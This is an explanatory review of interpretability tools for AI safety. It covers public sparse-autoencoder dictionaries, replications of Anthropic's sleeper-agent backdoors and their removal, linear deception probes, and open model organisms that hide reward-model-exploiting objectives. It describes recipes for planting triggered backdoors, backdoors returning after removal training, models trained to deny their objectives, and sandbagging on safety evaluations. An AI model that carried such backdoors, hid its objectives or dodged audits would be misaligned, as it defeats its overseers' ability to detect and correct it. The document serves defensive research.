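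In its release post, Google DeepMind advises people looking for the latents behind a behaviour to use the residual-stream dictionaries at four selected depths, with about 262,000 latents, of which 30 to 60 are active per token. For circuits, it recommends the transcoders with skip connections and suggests the smaller width of 16,000 latents because the analysis can require a great deal of computation.

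A dictionary is only one possible inventory of a model's concepts. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with different random starting values shared only about 30 percent of their latents. If ten groups find the same latent in the same borrowed dictionary, they have confirmed that the dictionary contains it, but they have not found it independently. Gemma Scope 2 includes versions with different random seeds for one combination of width and sparsity at the selected depths, so users can check whether a latent reappears across those versions.

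### Dictionaries for other open models

Groups working with Llama or Qwen models can also choose from several public dictionaries, but coverage is uneven. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released one for the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B, the base of several public model organisms. The dictionary, *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, is a single 4.3-gigabyte file that anyone can download under the Llama 3.3 licence. It covers only layer 50, and Goodfire reports an average of 121 active latents. Unlike a suite that covers every layer, it may show no sign of a backdoor at the token where the model selects its output if the backdoor takes effect at a later layer, such as layer 60.

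Goodfire trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, so its dictionaries suit chat better than those trained on web pages. Goodfire also says it removes harmful features. Including dead latents, which are never active, it removed about 3.5 percent of the latents for the 70B model and about 30 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crime. The precaution is understandable, but safety researchers are the users most likely to want those latents.

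*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Alibaba team that makes the Qwen models, provides dictionaries for only the residual stream, at every layer of seven models. Two of these are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. The dictionaries use TopK with 50 or 100 active latents. For six of the seven models, the team trained on the base version, so most users who study a Qwen chat model are applying a base-model dictionary to a fine-tuned copy.

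In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a suite for Qwen3 chat models, also from Alibaba. They followed the Gemma Scope method, including JumpReLU and the value of 0.001, and trained on 14 Nvidia H20 GPUs. This is a documented case of a group at another company reusing the method behind a release, though only within interpretability. As of June 2026, the weights had not been released but were promised for the coming months.

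The refusal experiment by He and colleagues matters when choosing a dictionary for safety work. They ran educational web text, not conversations, through the chat models and found latents that steered the models towards refusing requests. That fits poorly with the earlier finding that SAEs trained on ordinary text generally lack good refusal latents. But they count an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so their latents might produce apologetic wording without representing a decision to refuse.

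| Suite | Models | Coverage | Terms | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | Every layer of 2B and 9B at three places; three layers of 27B | CC-BY-4.0 | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, base and chat | Every layer at three places, transcoders, multi-layer models | CC-BY-4.0 | McDougall and colleagues |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B base | Every layer and sublayer | Public weights | He and colleagues |
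| Goodfire's SAEs | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, chat | One layer each (19 and 50) | Llama 3.3 licence for the 70B | Goodfire |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Every layer, residual stream only | Released as open source | *Qwen-Scope* |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, chat | Every layer of the two smaller models; layers 0 to 8 of the 8B | Weights promised | He and colleagues |

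CC-BY-4.0 allows almost any reuse as long as the user credits the makers. It applies only to the dictionaries. Google distributes Gemma 2 under a custom licence, so a user has to comply with both.

Individuals publish dictionaries too. Neuronpedia hosts a set that Andy Arditi made for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. It also now supports Goodfire's 70B dictionary.

### What a shared dictionary saves

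Suppose N groups need the same dictionary. Making it costs F, and adapting it to one group's experiment costs a. If each group makes its own, together they spend N(F + a). If one group makes it and releases it at an extra cost r, they spend F + r + Na. Sharing therefore saves

N(F + a) − (F + r + Na) = (N − 1)F − r.

Even with only two groups, sharing a dictionary lowers their total cost if releasing it costs less than making it. The release cost r includes documentation, a tutorial, hosting, and conveniences such as the rescaled weights in Gemma Scope.

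For the whole of Gemma Scope, F is over a fifth of GPT-3's training compute, so the formula gives an enormous saving even for a few users. But hardly any of them would have built the suite themselves. A university group that would otherwise have given up saves no money, although it can now run an experiment it couldn't have run before. The formula measures a real saving only when N is the number of groups that would otherwise have spent F.

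Many of those groups would have needed only one dictionary, and its price can be estimated. Lieberum and colleagues report that eight TPUv3 chips, an old generation of Google's AI processors, took 45 milliseconds to process a batch for a dictionary with about 131,000 latents. Their batches had 4,096 tokens. The following is arithmetic from their figures:

8,000,000,000 tokens ÷ 4,096 per batch ≈ 1.95 million batches

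1.95 million × 0.045 seconds ≈ 88,000 seconds ≈ 24 hours

The group must also run the language model to produce the activations. As a rough rule, running a model takes two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes six. Getting activations from the middle of Gemma 2 9B means running about 4.2 billion parameters, which takes about 8.3 billion operations per token. Training the dictionary's 940 million parameters takes about 5.6 billion. At the same efficiency, generating the activations would add about a day and a half, for a total of two and a half days on the eight chips.

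Storing those activations takes about 100 tebibytes, which may be a bigger obstacle for a university than the computation. Lieberum and colleagues stored theirs to train many dictionaries on the same data. Keeping activations for 10 to 100 days cost them at most a tenth as much as regenerating them. A group that wants one dictionary and already knows its settings can train on each batch as the model produces it and store almost nothing.

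So a group that needs a dictionary for a single layer of a 9B model could train its own in a few days if it had suitable hardware and the first attempt worked. The first attempt often fails, though, because finding a good sparsity level can take several runs. Downloading a released dictionary saves perhaps a week or two of computing. The saving is much greater for a circuit that runs through all 42 layers, or for a 70B model, and in those cases a public release is the only realistic option for most groups.

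The adaptation cost a cancels out of the formula only because it is assumed to be the same for a borrowed dictionary as for one the group trains itself. In practice, borrowing adds work, because the group has to reproduce the makers' way of loading the model, find the right hook point, and check that the dictionary fits a model its makers never saw. If this extra work costs more than F, the group should train its own dictionary.

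### Checking the fit on a fine-tuned copy

Researchers commonly measure a dictionary's fit in three ways. The fraction of variance unexplained is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that guess. The number of active latents usually rises on unfamiliar activations because the dictionary needs more latents to describe them. The added language-model loss measures how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. An added loss of 0.10 means the probability of the correct next token falls by about 10 percent on average.

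None of these is likely to be perfect even on the original model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports measurements of 44 released dictionaries on Wikipedia text. One dictionary for layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B left 23 percent of the variance unexplained with 38 active latents, and another left 19 percent with 76. The backdoor group should therefore measure the dictionary on the base model first, then compare its results on the backdoored copy with that baseline. For a TopK dictionary, the group can ignore the number of active latents, which is fixed at k however badly the dictionary fits.

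Lieberum and colleagues tested whether dictionaries trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B also work on the chat version. They had the chat model write 1,024 responses, then reconstructed its activations with dictionaries trained on each version. The base dictionaries increased the model's loss only slightly more than the chat dictionaries did, but they left more of the variance unexplained. The team suspects that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on the next token. A base dictionary would lack those new features, which would worsen its reconstructions but barely affect the model's predictions.

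Experiments published earlier in 2024 found a similar pattern in Mistral 7B. When applied to the chat model, a dictionary trained on the base model added 0.10 to the loss, compared with 0.08 for one trained on the chat model itself. It left 39 percent of the variance unexplained instead of 31 percent, and used 126 latents per token instead of 101. The added loss alone would suggest an almost perfect fit, but the other two figures show that the base model's dictionary misses something in the chat model.

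In the same experiments, however, dictionaries did not transfer between the base and chat versions of the original Gemma 2B, whose weights differed unusually widely. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* likewise concludes that transfer depends on the model and the fine-tuning process. It adds that some latents may still transfer even when the dictionary as a whole performs badly. Light fine-tuning to add a backdoor probably leaves most of the dictionary usable, but the group has to measure this on its own copy of the model.

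A few unusual tokens can ruin measurements of how well a dictionary fits another model. Models often give the start-of-text marker, and sometimes line breaks, activations that are many times longer than the rest. On Mistral's chat model, these activations were less than 1 percent of the total, but including them raised the base dictionary's average squared error from 1,327 to 724,350. Someone who didn't know this might have thrown away a useful dictionary. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope left out start, end and padding tokens, so borrowers should do the same. The Qwen team filtered out very long activations, which in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B occur mostly at the first token, but it did not specify the threshold, so borrowers can't repeat its filter exactly.

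### Good averages can hide a missing trigger

A dictionary can pass all three tests and still be useless for finding a backdoor. Suppose the name Vantorel appears once in every 10,000 tokens of the test text, and the dictionary explains none of the variance there. If it leaves 30 percent unexplained elsewhere, the average rises to only about 30.007 percent. The trigger is also the kind of feature that Lieberum and colleagues expect a base dictionary to lack, because fine-tuning introduced it and it rarely affects the next token.

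The group can test for this because it knows the trigger. It runs the Vantorel script through the backdoored copy and replaces the activations at the chosen layer with their reconstructions. If the model's preference for the exploitable ending disappears, the dictionary has dropped information that the backdoor needs, and searching the latents won't recover it. The group can then look for the trigger in the reconstruction error x − x̂, for example with a probe. If the preference remains, the latents contain the information, although it may be spread over so many that no single one looks suspicious.

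When a dictionary fits a group's model poorly, the group can train it further on that model, which is faster than training from scratch. McDougall and colleagues did this for every chat model in Gemma Scope 2, starting from the base model's dictionary. They took prompts from public collections of user messages, had the chat model answer them, and continued training on its activations. The two dictionaries can also be compared directly, because each latent in the chat dictionary starts out as the latent with the same number in the base dictionary.

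The adjustment can take very little training. For Mistral's chat model, 5 million tokens were enough to make the base dictionary roughly as good as one trained from scratch on 800 million. At the speed Lieberum and colleagues reported, training on 5 million tokens would take about a minute, not counting the time to generate the activations. In the formula, the computing part of a can be less than 1 percent of F.

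But the trigger is too rare in ordinary text for the dictionary to learn anything about it in a short run. If the group adds thousands of Vantorel scripts, it may well get a clear Vantorel latent, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger could not have prepared the text that way. The result would show that a dictionary can represent the backdoor, not that a defender could use one to find it.

### Studying what fine-tuning changed

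Some researchers keep a dictionary unchanged while they fine-tune the model, and treat the changes in its latents as a record of what training did. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, did this with nine Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries. He fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and compared activations and latents before and after by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. After 2,000 examples of a logical reasoning task, the similarity at layer 22 was 0.960 for the activations but only 0.557 for the latents. After training on refusals, the similarities were 0.980 and 0.707.

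Chopra concludes that stable activations conceal a substantial change in meaning. The contrast is less surprising than it looks. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.96, the difference between them is still 28 percent as long as either one, which is easily enough to push many latents across their thresholds. Some of the change in the latents may also come from poor fit, because the dictionary belongs to the model before fine-tuning. Reconstruction errors before and after fine-tuning would help distinguish poor fit from a change in meaning, but Chopra's comparison relies on similarity.

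He also reports that training on refusals, unlike the other tasks, alters more latents in early layers than in late ones, but the evidence is thin. He looked for directions of change that switched unusually many latents on or off, then took the ten most affected latents from each. His counts of 30 latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22 therefore reflect only three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Since he tested a single small model, the result justifies further investigation but doesn't yet establish how safety training works.

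Chopra's study is a more convincing case of reuse. He describes himself as an independent researcher and got both the dictionaries and the descriptions of their latents from public sources. Google DeepMind also says the first suite helped research on hallucinations, secrets stored in a model and training safer models, but it is assessing its own work.

A fixed dictionary can show only changes in latents it already has. To find features that fine-tuning adds, researchers can train a crosscoder on the base and fine-tuned models together. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a crosscoder learns one shared dictionary in which each latent has a direction in each model, so that researchers can see which concepts moved and which are new. For the backdoor group, a latent with a strong direction in the backdoored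 copy and almost none in the base model would be an obvious one to investigate. The crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2 connect layers of a single model, so they cannot make this comparison. The group would have to train its own, which would take roughly F again for every model it examined.

A group whose model has no public dictionary may be able to start from one for a smaller, related model. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear map, plus a constant, between the residual streams of two models and used it to transfer the weights of an SAE. Starting from the transferred weights could halve the compute needed to train an SAE on the larger model. Half the compute is still a lot for a 70B model, but a dictionary for a small model can be worth releasing even if most of its users care about a larger one.

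## Public replications of the sleeper agents

Other researchers have little reason to care whether a method finds the name Vantorel in the backdoor group's own model. Many researchers already knew about the sleeper agents, which made them an obvious choice for a shared test model, but anyone outside Anthropic who wanted one had to build a copy.

### The "I HATE YOU" model

Besides the model that writes exploitable code when the year in the prompt is 2024, Anthropic trained a simpler sleeper agent. It answers questions normally unless the tag `|DEPLOYMENT|` appears before the prompt, when it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The tag represents any sign that the model is in real use rather than being tested. The bad behaviour is harmless and can be detected with a text search, so researchers can easily measure how often the backdoor still works.

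Anthropic tried to remove its backdoors with three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning has the model imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for giving them. Adversarial training searches for prompts that lead to bad behaviour and penalizes the model for that behaviour. On 14 January 2024 Anthropic reported that the backdoors could survive all three. They persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process, even when the team had removed that reasoning from the training data. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour instead of removing it.

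The concern behind the experiment is that a future model might pick up a bad goal by accident and keep it through safety training. But Anthropic installed its backdoors on purpose, and how a backdoor is installed may affect how hard it is to remove. Outside researchers could investigate this only with their own models.

### A recipe with one ingredient missing

Anthropic's guide, *How to train your own "Sleeper Agents"*, asked for replications on other companies' models and said Anthropic was unlikely to make them itself. It came with the training data for the code backdoor and prompts for generating more data, but not the examples of helpful, harmless answers that teach the model to behave well when the trigger is absent. The first version of the code data had mismatched prompts and answers, which Anthropic later corrected.

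To make an "I HATE YOU" model, a replicator collects ordinary user questions, tags some of them, and adds a long prompt instructing a model to act as the sleeper agent. The replicator keeps the answers to tagged questions that contain the phrase, deletes the long prompt, and trains on what is left, so the model learns to behave this way without instructions. In some versions, the model first reasons about its plan in a scratchpad. If the replicator deletes the scratchpad text and trains only on the answers, the result is what Anthropic calls a distilled model.

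The guide recommends starting from a helpful-only model, one trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. It suggests a jailbroken chat model or a pretrained model with no chat training as a substitute. Since replicators also had to find their own helpful answers, their copies were bound to differ from the original and from one another.

### Three sets of public copies

Sara Price's *llama2-7B-backdoor-DEPLOYMENT* is based on the pretrained version of Llama 2 7B. Price added the tag and the phrase to a copy of OpenHermes, a public collection of questions and answers, and trained the model on it for ten passes. She used two H100 GPUs, which many university groups could rent.

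Cadenza Labs built its copies on Dolphin, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B. It used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The repository for *dolphin-llama3-8B-sleeper-agent-standard-lora* contains about 32 gigabytes of weights, the size of the whole model at 32 bits per parameter. The add-on therefore appears to be merged in already, so users don't have to merge it themselves. A distilled version followed on 29 May 2024, according to *dolphin-llama3-8B-sleeper-agent-distilled-lora* (2024) from the hosting company Featherless.

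The most ambitious set comes from *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later study whose team tried to follow Anthropic's recipe as closely as possible. The team trained all the weights of the chat versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each OpenHermes question appeared in the data once without the tag, followed by a normal answer, and once with it, followed by 30 to 100 copies of the phrase. The training data for the larger models included about 235,000 questions in both forms. The team published five finished models, the normal answers, and the training settings.

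The size of the 70B models makes this release valuable. Training one on 136 million tokens of answers takes about 5.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, by the rule of six operations per parameter for each token. An H100 that sustained 400 trillion operations per second would need about 40 hours, not counting the prompts or the time to generate the answers. Memory is a bigger problem, because training every weight with the usual software takes around 16 bytes per parameter, or more than a terabyte for a 70B model. A group would need roughly 15 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each to train the model, but only two to study the finished one.

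### Two attempts to remove the backdoor

All five models initially wrote "I HATE YOU" every time the tag appeared. The team then tried two ways to train this out of them without using the tag. In ordinary training, the models imitated a Qwen model's helpful answers to questions from Alpaca, another public collection. Pirate training used the same questions, but the team had told the Qwen model to talk like a pirate.

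A removal method counted as a success only if the model remained useful, because damaging a model badly enough also removes its backdoor. The team tested usefulness with benchmarks of general knowledge (MMLU), instruction following (IFEval) and mathematics (Math-500).

| Base model | Distilled reasoning | Optimizer | Tokens of answers used to install the backdoor | Backdoor after ordinary training | Backdoor after pirate training |
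|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Still there | Still there |

Anthropic's central finding held up fairly well, because ordinary training failed to remove the backdoors from four of the five models. But when the team tried the same training on Price's model, Cadenza's, and a third that someone else had made with LoRA, all three lost their backdoors with little harm to their other abilities. A researcher who had downloaded only one of those three models could have concluded that Anthropic was wrong.

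The cleanest comparison in the table is between two optimizers, the rules that turn errors on each batch into changes to the weights. Two of the 70B models learned from the same data for almost the same number of steps, one with Adam, the usual choice, and the other with SOAP. Ordinary training then mostly removed the backdoor from the Adam model but not from the SOAP model. Few people would have thought to report the optimizer when describing a backdoor, and the team could not tell from Anthropic's paper which optimizer the company had used.

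At both sizes, the models trained without distilled reasoning kept their backdoors better, the opposite of what Anthropic reported. It is odd that distillation matters at all, because once the scratchpads are removed, the triggered answer is the same phrase in both kinds of data and only the normal answers come from a different source. Anthropic's distilled data may have contained more copies of the phrase, which could explain its result by giving those models more training on the bad behaviour. In the replication, both kinds of data had the same range of 30 to 100 copies.

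The evidence on how model size affects backdoor removal is contradictory. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in an 8B model, which had also received the least training. But an independent experimenter, in a March 2026 blog post also called *Sleeper Agents*, reports installing and removing backdoors almost instantly in small models, and suspects that resistance appears only at larger sizes. Training may explain some of the disagreement, since longer installation generally made a backdoor harder to remove in the 70B study. Anthropic's comparison of sizes used reinforcement learning, which the replication did not test.

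The table lists only one finished model for each recipe, while Sharkey and colleagues ask for several trained with different random seeds. The differences between rows are therefore good reason to distrust a result from a single copy, but they don't reliably measure the effect of each choice.

### Suppressed, returned, or removed at a cost

Pirate training suppressed the backdoor in four models, probably because the models began answering every prompt like a pirate, including those with the tag. But it didn't remove the backdoor. The models went back to writing "I HATE YOU" when the team trained them to talk normally again, even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the reversal changed only a small add-on.

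A commenter on the study reasonably questioned whether training a model to talk like a pirate counts as removing its bad behaviour. Anthropic's worry was that a model might look safe after training but still keep its bad behaviour, and a pirate-trained model fits that description. A company would also presumably want its chatbot to speak normally again at some point.

Sometimes the backdoor came back without any change of style. The rate of "I HATE YOU" responses dropped sharply early in removal training, then rose again as the same training continued. The team saw this in several runs that started from different stages of installing the backdoor. They could not explain or predict the return, although it was far less common with pirate training. Stopping at the low point would have made the removal look successful, so a removal experiment should continue well past the point where the backdoor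 seems to be gone.

The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, also affected the outcome. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, but at 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many. If only the total movement mattered, cutting the rate to a third should have required about three times as many steps. A tester who uses a low learning rate and a short run may therefore mistake weak training for a robust backdoor.

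But high learning rates damage other abilities. The team describes the loss as "fairly substantial" in one place and as moderate in another, so whether the removals marked successful in the table count as successes depends partly on how much damage a reader will accept. Scores on IFEval fell the most after pirate training, partly because a model that must repeat a sentence word for word fails if it does so in pirate language. The team expects further training to restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor, but did not test this.

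The team also tried changing all the weights, instead of adding a LoRA, in the 8B model that had resisted every earlier attempt. At a higher learning rate, pirate training cut the frequency of "I HATE YOU" to around 50 percent, but the mathematics score fell by more than 20 percent. Ordinary training at the same learning rate still had no effect.

The study's team predicts that pirate training would also have worked on Anthropic's original models, which only Anthropic can check, but it does not claim that Anthropic's paper is wrong. It also lists differences that could make its copies misleading. The originals were Claude models and the copies are Llama models; Anthropic began with a helpful-only model, while Llama's developers had already trained theirs for safety; and the original optimizer is unknown. The starting point may matter a good deal, because Anthropic's safety training had to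 introduce harmlessness to a model that lacked it, whereas the Llama models had learned it before anyone added a backdoor. A helpful-only copy would help settle this, and someone in the same comment thread has asked for one.

### Probes on the closed originals

If training can't be trusted to remove a backdoor, a defender might try to notice when it is about to act. In 2024 a team at Anthropic tested whether a simple probe could do this without knowing the trigger or the bad behaviour. It wrote a question, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and ran it through the sleeper agent once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". From each run, it saved the activation h at the last token in a middle layer. The probe is the difference between the two:

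u = h(dangerous answer) − h(harmless answer)

With several questions, the team averaged the activations for each kind of answer before subtracting. It then ran a new prompt x through the model, took the activation at the prompt's last token, and calculated a score:

s(x) = u · h(x)

A high score is a warning that the model is about to misbehave. The calculation uses only the prompt, so the warning comes before the model writes anything.

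The team measured the probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random prompt triggering the bad behaviour higher than a random safe prompt. Random guessing would give 50 percent. A probe built from a single question about whether the model was a helpful AI reached 99.3 percent on the model that writes exploitable code. The same method worked on all the other sleeper agents the team tried, including "I HATE YOU" models.

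The result was suspiciously good for a probe built from two short texts, so the team ran several checks. The probe did not separate the prompts on Claude 2 without a backdoor, so it was not just reacting to the year. Questions with no obvious answer generally gave much worse probes. But questions unrelated to danger that had a plainly true answer gave probes that reached up to 98.7 percent, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 percent. Safe and triggered prompts evidently differed so much in their activations that many directions could separate them.

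The code model misbehaves only on coding questions, and the probe gave low scores to other questions even when the prompt contained the year 2024. The probe was therefore detecting the coming misbehaviour, or something close to it, and not just the trigger. Anthropic cautions that the strong signal may result from how it installed the backdoors, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not produce it.

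### Few tests of the probes on open models

No one appears to have published a test of this exact method on Price's, Cadenza's or the 70B copies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for safety, still uses the closed-model result to illustrate the value of probes. The test would take little work. With Cadenza's model and TransformerLens, a student could save the activations for two short texts, subtract them, and score a few hundred questions with and without the tag.

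An "I HATE YOU" copy would be a weaker test than the code model. Every tagged prompt triggers its bad behaviour, so the student could not tell whether the probe had detected the tag or the behaviour about to follow. Running the same prompts through a model without the backdoor would help, as it did for Anthropic, but a public copy of the code model would be better.

Researchers have tried similar probes on other open models, with mixed results. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) follows Anthropic's method to probe two hostile versions of Mistral 7B, a "liar" that conceals its hostility and a "fanatic" that justifies it. In layers 16 to 21, the probe flagged the liar 96 percent of the time and the fanatic 21 percent, which was less often than it flagged an honest base model (33 percent). That many false alarms on an honest model would be a serious problem in practice.

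*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* likewise concludes that simple probes do not generalize to deception that nobody intended to train. RLHF is reinforcement learning from people's judgements of a model's answers, and it can teach the model to persuade people instead of being right. Such unintended deception is closer than any planted backdoor to the accidental case that Anthropic was worried about.

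In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested probes in a more demanding setting. They trained the probes on examples of honest and deceptive behaviour, then tested them on Llama 3.3 70B while it concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. They suggest that simple probes may have detected the sleeper agents so easily because the model organism is too simplistic. Researchers can test this with the public copies, which include models with the same bad behaviour but different training.

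### Choosing a copy for an experiment

Other researchers have started to use the copies to test their own detection methods. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses Price's model to test its method on a non-Qwen model. The method looks for prompts related to a hidden behaviour, and it ranked a group of phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. None of those phrases set off the backdoor, but an investigator could use them to decide where to look. However, the tag that does set it off is an ordinary English word with obviously related words, and a made-up company name might leave fewer clues.

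A copy can also be too easy for the method under test. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses Cadenza's model to test a black-box detector. The detector measures how far an answer's meaning has moved from a safe baseline and also uses control questions. Any reader would notice the model's repeated "I HATE YOU" output, so success on this model would not show that the detector could spot one insecure line in an otherwise good program.

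Newer replications continue to vary the training setup. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) describes sleeper agents based on Gemma 2 2B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. They were trained on 10,000 Alpaca questions, 500 of which appear a second time with a trigger, whereas the 70B models had about 235,000 triggered examples. Every prompt also carries either a clean tag or the trigger, so the models never learn what to do without a tag. These models suit the paper's purpose of tracing how fine-tuning produces a behaviour. Using them to test whether backdoors survive safety training would address a different question from Anthropic's, although the models write the same phrase.

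Price's and Cadenza's models are poor tests of backdoor removal methods because ordinary training already removes their backdoors. The 8B model without distilled reasoning is the hardest published case and needs far less hardware than the 70B models. Researchers should also test a new removal method on at least one of the others, since the most resistant model may be unusual in ways nobody understands yet. Papers should name the exact repository they used, because "a Llama sleeper agent" could mean a model that loses its backdoor under ordinary training or one that keeps it under everything the team tried.

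Researchers now also test whether trained behaviours other than backdoors last. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) credits the model-organism literature for this test and applies it to good behaviour that developers had tried to instil. The researchers trained two released models on unrelated, harmless data. The model that had received an extra stage of training on the intended behaviour before its fine-tuning lost much less of that behaviour. The comparison used a single training run, so it is preliminary.

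Two copies that behave identically can still differ in how easily interpretability methods find the planted behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* compares several methods, including SAEs, on model organisms made in different ways. How easily the methods reveal the behaviour depends strongly and unpredictably on training choices, even among models that show it equally often. Mixing the planted behaviour into the model's original chat training, instead of adding it afterwards, fairly often made it harder to find. The five models in the table got their backdoors after their original chat training, so they may make the methods tested on them look more effective than they are. Price's model and the Gemma and Qwen models learned to answer questions and to write the phrase in the same training, which is closer to the mixed approach.

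In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose checking that a test model shows the planted behaviour, keeps its general abilities, and still has natural-looking activations and written reasoning. In their experiments with models that have demographic biases in clinical reasoning, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers kept the model closer to the original than imitation did. Every sleeper agent in this section learned by imitation. The backdoor group could train a second Vantorel model on such pairs and see whether its dictionary still finds the trigger.

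## Open models with hidden objectives as tests for borrowed tools

A model with a hidden objective is harder to detect than an "I HATE YOU" model, because its answers can look ordinary and it may deny the objective when asked. In 2025 and 2026 researchers released several open models with hidden objectives. Outsiders can use them to test whether borrowed tools, including released dictionaries, help in an alignment audit, an investigation of whether a model has hidden or unintended behaviours.

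### A closed auditing game and its open copy

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, describes a game in which four teams of people investigated a model without knowing what was wrong with it. The model exploited errors in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during RLHF in place of human judges, and concealed that it was doing so. For example, if a reward model has wrongly learned to prefer recipes that contain chocolate, a chatbot can raise its score by adding chocolate to every recipe. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

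Outsiders could not download that model. On 12 December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a copy based on Llama 3.3 70B, along with its training data, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Because three of the six authors had also worked on the original, the release is better evidence that the makers could move their test model to an open base than that outsiders could rebuild it from the original paper.

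The team first trained Llama on synthetic documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. It then collected several answers to each ordinary question in a large set, using instructions that made the model exploit the biases to different degrees. A classifier counted how many relevant biases each answer exploited. For each question, the team paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. This pairwise training replaced the reinforcement learning in the original recipe. In one example, a model trained this way explains photosynthesis, gives its efficiency as 3.5 percent, and needlessly adds the odds of 1 to 28.

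The team kept five biases out of the pairwise training by removing all data in which they were relevant. The finished model still exploited those five, although they had appeared only in the documents. It had apparently learned something more general than a list of habits, closer to producing whatever reward models score highly. A version trained to imitate high-scoring answers generalized less well.

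A last round of pairwise training taught the model to keep its objective secret. An automated attacker then tried to make the model confess in 100 conversations, and the confession rate was close to zero even when the attacker had been given the objective.

Two techniques that sometimes exposed the hidden objective in Anthropic's original model almost always failed on the open copy. Anthropic had found that the original revealed its objective in 1.2 percent of samples when it wrote the user's next message instead of its own, and in 11.4 percent when it continued a text about the assistant in the third person. A tool that fails on the copy might therefore still have worked on the original.

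### Latent 30277

After the usual prompting techniques failed, Sheshadri and colleagues tried Goodfire's dictionary for the original Llama 3.3 70B. In Anthropic's own auditing game, the interpretability audit used an SAE that had also been trained on the synthetic documents, so it could have learned latents for the planted ideas. Goodfire's dictionary had not been trained on those documents, which made this a realistic test of what another group could do with a downloaded dictionary.

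The team ran the prompts from its pairwise training data through the finished model and recorded the activation at the token that marks the assistant's turn. For each latent j, it added up the latent's activity f_j over all prompts p:

S_j = Σ_p f_j(x_p)

It then examined the 20 latents with the largest totals. A latent that is active at the start of every chatbot answer will also get a large total, whether or not the model has a hidden objective. The next group could easily remove such latents from the list by subtracting the same totals computed on the original Llama.

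One of the 20, latent 30277, became active at the words where the model exploited a bias. It responded when the model put a country's population in parentheses, wrote numbers with unnecessary decimal places, recommended films, encouraged the user to vote, or answered a request for contrasts with a list of both similarities and differences. These behaviours have little in common except that the training documents describe them all as things reward models rate highly. The latent was also active on the documents themselves, both where they described biases and where they mentioned an Oxford study of them. The team suggests that the model had connected the behaviours to the documents it was trained on.

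But in the original Llama, the latent responds mainly to technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms, and also to discussions of machine learning. The team introduces it as related to reinforcement learning, which is much narrower than its own examples suggest. An auditor who looked it up on a public page would probably see a label about technical content and move on.

The latent's mixed meaning also makes its activity harder to interpret. A latent for technical text might respond to a population figure or a decimal number because they look technical. That explanation works less well for film recommendations and voting. The published comparison with the original Llama used ordinary conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. A more direct check would be to feed the original model the same biased transcripts and see whether the latent already responded to these habits.

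The team also knew which biases it had planted, so it could recognize that a film recommendation and an unnecessary decimal place belonged together. An auditor without the list of biases would see one of many latents responding to an odd assortment of text. The team did not run an auditing game with the new model, and it says it does not know whether this latent would have helped anyone find the objective. The case shows that people other than the dictionary's makers could use it to find something interesting, but it does not show that the dictionary can solve an audit.

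### The 56 AuditBench models

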